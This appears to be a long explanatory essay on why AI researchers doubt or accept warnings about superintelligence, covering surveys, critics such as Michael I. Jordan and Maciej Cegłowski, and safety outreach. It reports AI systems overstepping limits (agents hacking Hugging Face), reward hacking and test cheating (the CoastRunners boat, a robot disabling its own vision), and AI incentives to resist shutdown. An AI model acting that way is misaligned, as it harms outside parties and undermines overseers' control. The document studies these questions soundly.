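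| They think AI will control people or come into conflict with them | 11 | 15% |
| They overestimate the state of the art in other ways | 10 | 14% |
| They underestimate the distance to general, open-ended tasks | 9 | 12% |
| They expect humans to become obsolete | 7 | 9% |
| They pay too much attention to fiction | 7 | 9% |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | 8% |

Some replies fell into several groups, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Still, complaints about fiction and sentience were less common than complaints that the public overestimates the technology. Two respondents made the opposite complaint, that people think strong AI is further away than it is.

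Grace thought that the three groups about the state of the art and the distance to AGI expressed one view. In this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large part of everything it can do, and it often fails on slight variations of them. People have to specify each problem very precisely, and it would be wildly ambitious to go from there to a machine that could wander out into the world and "live a successful life as a rat". Grace took this seriously as a criticism of people like herself. She wrote that it would be shocking if she were right about the state of the art and machine learning researchers were wrong, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she might have thought.

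Ten years later, her deference looks only partly justified. Among the survey respondents who were asked, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would, within ten years, routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The definition required the AI to choose the theorems too. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 don't quite meet it, because people supplied the problems, but they come far closer than a 5% estimate would suggest. Other respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, within 35 years. After ten years, models are solving open research problems, which is well beyond that level.

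The respondents did not underestimate everything. They gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker within five and a half years, and no robot did so by 2022. They may have been right that the public overrated the AI of 2016. But knowing what a system can't do today is different from predicting how long it will take to improve, and they were much less reliable at predicting.

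Grace also suspected that the researchers had partly misunderstood the disagreement. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so they conclude that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. She called this a "weak impression", but there was some evidence for it. Nick Bostrom and the outgoing director of MIRI had both expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did. Explaining again how primitive the software was would not have reassured them, because they already agreed that it was. Grace's explanation fits 2026 less well, now that Jacob Coxon and many of his former colleagues do expect the danger within years.

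Grace was less impressed by the replies about unemployment, sudden events and conflict between people and machines. She pointed out that these are questions about the effects of AI on society, which social scientists haven't settled either. A machine learning researcher who predicts what automation will do to wages is also speaking outside their field.

### Outsiders and insiders

The complaint about outsiders fairly described the headlines in early 2015, when the best-known people warning about superintelligence were Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. It was less accurate as a history of the idea. Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, was also an insider.

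Norbert Wiener, another early worrier, invented cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. In a feedback loop, a machine measures the state of the world, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In *Science on Screen*, the Cornell computer scientist Dean (2026) says this loop is in some sense the skeleton of every autonomous system in use today. Wiener anticipated most of Russell's argument in 1960, when he warned in the journal *Science* that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

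Scott Alexander's 2015 list on Slate Star Codex named ten living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the practical dangers would become important after that. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on learning from rewards, warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Alexander chose people because they had made such statements, so his list is not evidence of how common the opinion was. Not everyone on it wanted to prevent superintelligence; the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

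By 2026 the most prominent people giving the warning came from inside the field. Russell still gives it, as do Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. According to Fortune, Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that building much smarter machines with "their own preservation goals" would be "like creating a competitor to humanity". In September 2026 the political scientist José Marichal mentioned that 20 researchers and two of the three "godfathers of AI" had written a new report on an intelligence explosion (Marichal, 2026, *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?*). The two are presumably Hinton and Bengio, because LeCun rejects the idea.

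The warning has distinguished supporters, so critics can no longer dismiss it as something only amateurs believe. That doesn't make it true, and LeCun is as distinguished as they are. Expertise also matters more for some steps of the argument than for others. An engineer is well placed to judge whether a program could improve its successors, but training in neural networks is little help with political questions, such as whether governments would switch off a profitable system in time.

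### Promises and AI winters

Researchers have another reason to dislike grand talk about thinking machines: it has hurt their field before. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science research council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and the country cut most of its university research on AI. American military funding for the subject shrank in the same decade. Another collapse followed in the late 1980s, after companies spent heavily on expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules) and found them costly to maintain. Researchers call these periods AI winters.

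The winters made people cautious, and some stopped using the words "artificial intelligence" in grant applications. David McAllester, a Chicago professor on Alexander's list, observed that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He preferred the attitude of John McCarthy, who gave the field its name and used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away.

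Researchers with this history hear a warning about superintelligence as another promise the field can't keep. But the broken promises that preceded the AI winters came largely from researchers and from companies with something to sell. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, both safety advocates and the executives who told investors to expect it will have been wrong, but investors are more likely to cut funding because of what the executives promised than because of what the advocates feared.

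### Michael I. Jordan's complaint

Michael I. Jordan, the emeritus professor at Berkeley who called superintelligence a science-fiction term, makes the most developed version of this complaint. He objects to the field's name as well as the fears about it. In a 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he said he had never thought of himself as an AI researcher. As he tells it, methods such as decision trees came mostly from statistics and operations research, the mathematics of planning. They became known as machine learning and were later used to run supply chains, commerce and transport. He said the label "AI" came back only when programs began to produce fluent language. He also called "AGI" a PR term that confuses young people.

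Jordan had been making this case for years. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he called for less hype and for an engineering discipline centred on people, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Stephen José Hanson published a rebuttal and later debated the subject with him on video. Jordan's essay appeared again in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2019, along with another whose title recommended learning to "Love Economics". In autumn 2026, he told Cerf, for the French newspaper Libération, that it had been obvious the term would create "the hysteria we're seeing now".

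Jordan wants the field to treat intelligence as something social. People are intelligent partly because they pool knowledge and trade with one another, so he argues in a lecture abstract for the Collège de France that designers should think about markets, incentives and contracts as well as data and computing power. He also wants systems to report how uncertain they are. His team's method for this, prediction-powered inference, is useful but rarely makes the news. It uses a few measured cases to correct a large number of predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 10,000 proteins have some property. A laboratory tests 200 of them and finds the property in 35%, but the model had predicted 45% for those 200. The model was ten points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 30%, and the method uses the size of the individual errors to set the margin of error.

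Jordan is most bothered by the effect on people of 20 or 25 who want to build something useful. He says the leaders of the field have had their fun and now tell young people either that the work is too dangerous to continue or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. "That is so demoralizing," he said in the podcast. He offers no data on how many students feel this way, and a demoralizing prediction can still be correct. He acknowledges that his complaint applies to enthusiasts as much as to alarmists, so young people would still hear that machines are about to replace them even if every safety advocate stopped talking.

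Jordan was harsher about the people giving the warnings. When Cerf asked whether Coxon's fear was common among young researchers, he answered, "Not among researchers". He said it was found among young employees of the AI companies, many of whom "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. He compared them to the people who talked in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. He said that when they resign, they claim to give up money but already have their stock options.

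Some of this is wrong. Coxon worked on pretraining, which is engineering, and left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, though he kept some in OpenAI. AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers showed that the fear is not confined to company staff. Jordan's programme depends on economists and other social scientists, so he can't consistently treat a degree outside engineering as a disqualification. He is more convincing when he says that people who have never built a product for ordinary customers may not know how much discipline it takes.

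Jordan criticized Hinton but not Bengio, who "takes action" on safety. By Jordan's account, Hinton believes that researchers understand how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make many copies, combine what the copies learn, and get exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps was credible. But combining what copies learn is already routine. Engineers train a large model by running many copies of it on different batches of data and merging the resulting adjustments, so every copy benefits from data that only other copies processed. People can't combine what they learn this way. It is much easier to doubt that anyone understands the brain or that this pooling leads to exponential growth.

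### The charge of recklessness

Jordan himself calls some AI developers reckless. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Jordan told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents act freely. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He blamed Silicon Valley's science-fiction dreams and its assumption that China must be doing the same.

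A safety advocate would agree with most of that and add that an agent that breaks into another company's systems is an early example of the problem Russell described. Jordan calls it bad engineering, and he dismisses the companies' calls for a slowdown as "theater". In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, a podcast episode from late November, Schrepel describes his frustration with a debate split between people who want to build ever bigger systems and people who fear the machines will kill everyone.

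These criticisms concern a few companies. Someone who forecasts demand for a supermarket has no part in the race that Coxon described, but may still have to defend it to friends and family. The surveys have made this worse, because a critic can ask why researchers carry on if so many of them see a real chance of catastrophe. Part of the answer is that they also see a chance of enormous benefits. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that even among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. That explains why a reasonable person might continue, but it doesn't settle whether researchers may take such a gamble on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

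### Judging an idea by its believers

People who worry about superintelligence have been mocked too. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016, published as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) and subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asked the audience to imagine people in funny robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. The householder can take what he calls the inside view and examine their arguments, which may prove irrefutable, or take the outside view, notice the robes and the remote compound, and conclude that this is a cult.

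Cegłowski made a case against superintelligence from both views. Some of his inside arguments have aged badly:

- He said that trained networks have no part that anyone could keep tweaking to make them better, short of retraining them on more data. He was right that the successes came from simple networks and vast amounts of data. But an AI doesn't have to operate on its own brain if it can help engineers build the next model, as models at Anthropic now do.
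- He expected a young AI to need decades of care, because more intelligent animals have longer childhoods. Developers train language models in months.
- He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to persuade people to act for it. OpenAI's agents didn't need to persuade anyone at Hugging Face.

He also argued that programmers who can't build a secure webcam will never build a superintelligence with reliably good values. This argument supports Bostrom's concern that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but it isn't a reason to think there won't be one.

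Cegłowski's outside arguments were about how believing in superintelligence affects people. He called the belief a religion for atheists, with a godlike machine, an approaching apocalypse and an urgent need for money. He counted four ways it offers immortality, and thought it encouraged grandiosity, because nothing else seems worth working on if trillions of future lives are at stake. He said some believers had begun to act like the scheming machines they imagined. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI.

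An argument about the believers' character can be legitimate. Most people can't check a long technical argument, and a clever speaker can make a false one sound convincing. Cegłowski borrowed this point from an essay by Scott Alexander, who had learned to distrust his own judgement after finding one crank history after another persuasive. Listeners who can't check an argument may reasonably ask who is making it and what they stand to gain. The believers' character also matters when deciding who should run the AI industry, and Cegłowski's worry about that has held up better than his remarks on networks.

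People who believe superintelligence is dangerous would feel urgent and ask for money whether the danger was real or imaginary, so their urgency is poor evidence either way. The promise of immortality is more suspicious, because it gives people a reason to want the idea to be true. But it is a reason to hope for a kind superintelligence, and does little to explain why anyone would expect a hostile one to kill them.

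Safety advocates look foolish when compared with doomsday cults, which have all been wrong, but prudent when compared with physicists who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. The group of advocates has also changed, and in 2026 it includes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

Cegłowski opened his talk with a case in which scientists used the inside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust it because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, so nobody can do the same calculation for AI. That is why people fall back on judging the believers, but it also means the sceptics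 can't show that there is a margin of safety.

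## Why is the subject harder to raise in universities than in AI companies?

A researcher who takes superintelligence seriously risks ridicule, but the risk seems to depend on the workplace. In a study published in March 2026, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed researchers about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and might set off an intelligence explosion. People at frontier AI companies said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their managers encouraged them to. Academics discussed it much less, and some participants thought doing so could harm an academic's reputation.

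### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviewers sought prominent participants with a range of opinions, deliberately included contrarians, and ended each interview by asking who else they should talk to, so the sample was not random.

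Field, a doctoral student at the University of Louisville, had 14 core questions and followed up where an answer needed it. One question was whether participants and their colleagues regularly talked about automated AI research, and whether they were worried or excited. Field then listed themes from the transcripts and counted the interviews containing each one. A language model helped sort participants into categories. Given a research question, it picked out the relevant passages and assigned a number to each participant's position.

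Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often that computing power would run short. At least 11 participants therefore both named the risk and doubted that growth would be explosive.

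Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought automating research would take conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance, but still expected AI to find much more efficient ways to train models within a year or two. A professor saw no obstacle to automating everything a PhD student does.

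With so few participants, chance could account for some of the gap. The gap between the nine academics and the seven company researchers would be widest if all five people who did not rank automated research among the worst risks were academics. Five people picked at random from those 16 would all be academics about 3% of the time. If only four of the five were academics and the other worked for a nonprofit, the comparison would be with four people picked at random from the 16, who would all be academics about 7% of the time.

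The response rate was low, and an academic who considers the subject silly has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The finding of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about the whole field. If the most dismissive academics did not take part, the gap between universities and companies may be wider than it appears from the interviews.

Field alone devised the themes, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have counted them the same way. Field also used a language model to sort the answers, and the sample instructions included whether each participant worked at a company or a university. If the model has absorbed the stereotype of the sceptical professor, it might classify an ambiguous answer from a university researcher as sceptical. Field could easily check this by removing the affiliations and running the sorting again.

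The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains people for AI safety research, funded the study. In a January essay, Field (2026) warned that humans could fall so far behind future AIs that they lose out through natural selection. The funding and Field's views are good reasons for someone with different sympathies to repeat the interviews, but they don't invalidate the existing ones.

### What an academic risks

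The professor who expected AI to do a PhD student's work said colleagues were sceptical because scepticism is part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Reviewers show their competence by finding flaws, and they can find many in a claim about a machine that doesn't exist yet. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in 2023, Krueger wrote that no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system will kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for that reason.

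Another participant said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A third said that academics can't talk about it or they will "lose funding or something". This remark is weak evidence that funders punish academics for discussing the subject, because it is vague and the speaker appears to have worked at a company. The speaker had just described such conversations as ones "we have at work".

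An academic may avoid the subject for fear of being refused a grant, even if no funder has ever refused one for that reason. Someone could measure the actual penalty by sending reviewers two versions of a research proposal with identical experiments, one mentioning an intelligence explosion and the other only automated machine learning. If reviewers scored the first version lower, the fear would be justified.

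Some academics may also overestimate how many colleagues would laugh at them for raising the subject. In the 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 58% wanted their field to make understanding AGI a significant priority. But a junior academic still has reason to worry, since one hostile reviewer can get a paper rejected. An embarrassing prediction also hurts a researcher's reputation more than a failure to foresee something, because people remember who made the prediction, while most of the profession shares the failure.

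In AI companies, the incentives seem to favor raising the subject. One company researcher was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". The researcher also found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the issue than many politicians. However, it is easier to tell an employer that its product may become enormously powerful than to tell it to stop making it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before arguing publicly for stopping, though several of his former colleagues then supported him without resigning.

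Safety advocates can also put pressure on one another. Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community in 2024 by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike. Members of such a group may find it awkward to say that superintelligence is a long way off.

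### Four explanations for the gap

The participants gave several reasons why companies and universities see the matter differently. One said that people inside the companies have watched the models improve and remember the objections that turned out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. Academics also mentioned the field's decades of broken promises.

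Krueger had favoured the historical explanation before the study began. In his New Scientist article, he recalled assuming that AI researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". He wrote that several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower goals such as self-driving cars. He may well be right, but the study's support for his explanation is less impressive because he was one of its authors.

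All four explanations could be partly true. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Company staff see stronger models first | Academics move towards the companies' view after they get access to unreleased models |
| Believers join companies | Future company staff already differ from their colleagues while still at university |
| Companies profit from bold claims | Company staff predict faster progress in public than in confidential forecasts |
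| Academics remember failed promises | Professors who lived through an AI winter are more sceptical than younger colleagues |

The most useful study would follow the same people over time. Suppose that 40% of researchers who are about to join a company expect an intelligence explosion, compared with 20% of colleagues who stay at the university. A year later, the figures are 60% and 25%. The 20-percentage-point gap existed before anyone changed jobs, which points to selection. It then grew by 15 points, presumably because of something about working at the company. To find out whether seeing unreleased models or social pressure caused that growth, researchers could show the same models to academics and see whether they changed their minds too.

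Nobody has run that study, but there is some evidence on each explanation. Early access to models probably matters, although one company participant relied on evidence that anybody, including academics, could have used. This person took METR's public measurements, assumed that the time horizon would double every four months, and guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. On that schedule, models would reach 40 hours in about spring 2027. METR's figures from November 2026 point to early 2027 instead, though they come from harder tasks.

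Access may matter more in future. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable research systems for internal use, which would leave academics to judge progress from whatever the companies chose to disclose. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and some suggested compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their own research. Such reports would help regulators and help show whether academics are sceptical because they lack information.

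James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, is among those who suspect exaggeration. In a December 2025 Noema article, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he wrote that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. He said the idea came from "particular corridors of power" and owed little to scientific consensus. He is right that the companies have an interest in being believed, but their predictions have held up better than his explanation would suggest.

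Mathematics is the clearest case. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. An AI-assisted proof settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such rapid progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". One success doesn't prove Schmidt's good judgement, because an executive who always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever it happens. Still, the published researchers' median estimate was about 28 years too late, and that error is hard to blame on company hype.

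### Larger panels find less disagreement

Company staff and academics seem to expect much the same future, judging by forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which began in 2025. The panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute compared every pair of groups on every question about AI progress in the first three rounds. It found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals within each group disagreed widely.

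This result is hard to reconcile with a deep divide between companies and universities, but the institute's industry group isn't the same as Field's. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at one of five leading AI companies, and the institute counted the chip maker Nvidia among the five. If those 20 people gave an event a probability 20 percentage points higher than academics did, and the other 56 agreed with the academics, the industry group's average would be only about five points higher. A difference that small could easily go undetected in a panel of this size. The count of 408 also covers six pairings, only one of which compares computer scientists with industry staff.

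The participants in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) were closer to the people Field interviewed. The study compared forecasts by staff at the organisations that build frontier models with those of academic economists and other groups. Forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. The median member of every group, company staff included, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which is slightly above official forecasts but far from explosive growth. Economists are a poor substitute for machine learning professors, but the result suggests that company staff don't all share the expectations of their most outspoken colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of AI safety work, funded the study, which is a reminder that a funder's interests don't dictate the findings.

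Field's earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is consistent with this. It covered 111 AI professionals, about two thirds of them academics, and Field found little agreement within or between professions on how soon to build AGI.

The panels and the interviews may both be right if the two workplaces differ more in what people feel able to say than in what they believe. A panelist risks little by making a forecast, but someone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a faculty meeting has to face colleagues afterwards. If so, more academics take the idea seriously, and more people in the companies doubt it, than their conversations suggest. However, the interviews were confidential too, and they found a difference in belief. The two groups may simply disagree more about intelligence explosions than about economic growth or coding tests.

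The panel's answers are also a rough test of whether better public models change outsiders' minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Superforecasters seldom have access to unreleased models, so they were presumably reacting to what the public could see. If academics respond the same way, some of their scepticism should fade as new models come out.

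### China and Europe

Some participants told Field that scepticism was also widespread outside America. A professor in China said that when he wrote about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, readers thought it was either impossible or years away. He said Chinese AI companies were focused on applications and weren't thinking about taking over the world. "They just want to use AI to make some money," he said. Several participants described similar doubts in Europe, especially in Germany and the United Kingdom, and a PhD student contrasted them with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

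Field and colleagues call these international comparisons speculative, since a handful of people can't represent a continent. But the remarks about China complicate the explanations for the gap. Chinese developers also build advanced models and want to impress customers, so if a commercial motive were enough to make people talk about superintelligence, they would talk about it a lot too. Their reported indifference suggests that Silicon Valley's culture matters, as well as working for a company. The American companies in the study are concentrated in one region, where staff change employers easily and read the same essays.

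### Self-improvement becomes a conference topic

Recursive self-improvement seems to be getting easier for academics to raise. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro where they could submit papers on it. ICLR (2026) described the subject as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The speakers came from Google DeepMind and from universities such as Yale, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, and employees of Tencent and ByteDance helped to organise it, so at least some people at Chinese companies find the subject worth their time.

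Much of the ICLR workshop's programme might not resemble what I. J. Good had in mind. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, including one each on automated AI research, better memory for AI agents, and agents that improve academic presentations. In most of this work, a self-improving system revises its answers, instructions or stored experience, often within limits its designers set. Researchers can do this work without believing in superintelligence. On the workshop's website, the organisers called self-improvement a "concrete systems problem" and grouped alignment, security and safety into one of six themes.

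An engineer can therefore study self-improving AI without mentioning extinction, which probably helps make the topic respectable. Safety advocates may still benefit, because measuring how quickly a system improves itself provides evidence about an intelligence explosion, whatever the researcher's purpose.

The change is uneven. In July, none of the 44 workshops at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main meetings, was devoted to recursive self-improvement. The organisers chose them from 247 proposals, at least 60 of which had some version of "agentic AI" in the title (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). The programme did include workshops on AI scientists, the safety of agents and technical AI governance, so academics could discuss parts of the problem under other names.

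The phrase "intelligence explosion" now appears in more prestigious publications. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a March 2026 article in *Science* called "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion". One of the *Science* article's three authors is Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 Noema essay against making extinction a priority. The same reference list includes reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI is speeding up their own research, and much of the detailed evidence still comes from the companies.

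## How have safety advocates tried to win researchers over?

Advocates who wanted machine learning researchers to work on AI safety had to overcome the subject's crackpot reputation in universities. Most of them changed how they described the problem and mentioned superintelligence only later or not at all. Others blamed the researchers and compared their doubts to climate change denial.

### A letter that both camps could sign

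The first big attempt was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). LeCun, Etzioni and other sceptics signed it, and so did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The letter doesn't use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and it states its aim in everyday language: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January 2015. The total has since passed 11,000.

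Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the whole field's reputation. He found it in a sentence that hardly anyone could reject. LeCun could sign it as a call for reliable software, and Yudkowsky as a plea to prevent extinction. The organisers didn't hide the worry about superintelligence, since the research agenda attached to the letter quoted Eric Horvitz on the possibility of losing control of such systems, but readers had to open that second document to find it.

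### Faults that researchers could test

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned the worry into a list of possible experiments. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called their subject "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of a real system. They brought up superintelligence to explain why they would leave it aside. In their view, extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

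- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Limited oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

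Designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a way to penalise side effects in general. One option is a penalty that grows with the difference between the room's present state and its state at the start, but the robot would then resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. A second option is to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't safe when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third is to penalise influence, measured by how much information the robot's choices carry about what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

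A doctoral student could reproduce any of these failures in a small program and write a paper about it. The list also impressed some opponents, including Dubhashi and Lappin.

The best-known example of reward hacking came six months later. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. Such a program tries different actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more points. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for finishing the race. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a program with a high score would also finish.

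The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. As a made-up example, suppose the whole course has 100 targets and takes five minutes, while one circle of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds. In five minutes, the boat completes 40 circles and hits 120 targets. Points were the program's only measure of success, and circling earned more of them than racing.

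Clark and Amodei suggested having the program imitate people, who finish the race, or having people judge its attempts, but they warned that these remedies could have faults too. The example works well on engineers because it requires neither consciousness nor malice, and because many of them have written a faulty reward function themselves. But the boat program did not resist being fixed, which is what advocates fear a superintelligence would do.

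The evidence has grown since then. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) traces reward hacking from the boat and other simple exploits to deliberate cheating, and then to coordinated cyberattacks by AI systems acting on their own. Results were mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out, Stanford postdoctoral researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the case for concern. According to the project's overview, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. The other five came through recommendations.

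Gates explained the method in a talk that June. The first email did not mention danger, because that might have attracted people who already cared about it. In the interviews, Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI capable of running a company, and put two claims to them:

| Claim | Called it valid at some point | Common objections |
|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 of 95 | Normal progress will solve it; people aren't aligned with one another either; developers will test systems first |
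| Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and this is dangerous | 55 of 91 | Nobody would design the goal that way; people or other AIs would supervise the system |

In the final counts, 58% of researchers accepted the claim about goals and 60% accepted the one about shutdown, although Gates said in the talk that they had been much less likely to agree with the shutdown claim. At least 18 people called the claim about goals valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another, and at least 15 did the same with the shutdown claim. Academics were slightly more willing than people in industry to accept both claims, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

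Researchers often complained about the public's image of AI, as respondents to the 2016 survey had when asked about misunderstandings. Researchers kept encountering comparisons to the Terminator, the killer robot from the films, and told Gates that this was "not a Terminator situation". Gates agreed, and in the talk compared a dangerous AI to a person who steps on ants without hating them. In the interviews, Gates steered people away from discussing consciousness.

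In the interim results from 86 interviews, about 76% of researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the name for the problem that advocates accused them of neglecting. Some of those could not have defined it. As in Field's later survey, unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. That doesn't make the objections bad. Gates was sympathetic to the argument that it is too early to worry, and thought it would probably be right to wait if AGI were 300 years away.

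The interviews were also an attempt at persuasion, since Gates argued back. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are good results for an hour on Zoom, but they are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 was probably lower. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive.

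### What researchers liked to read

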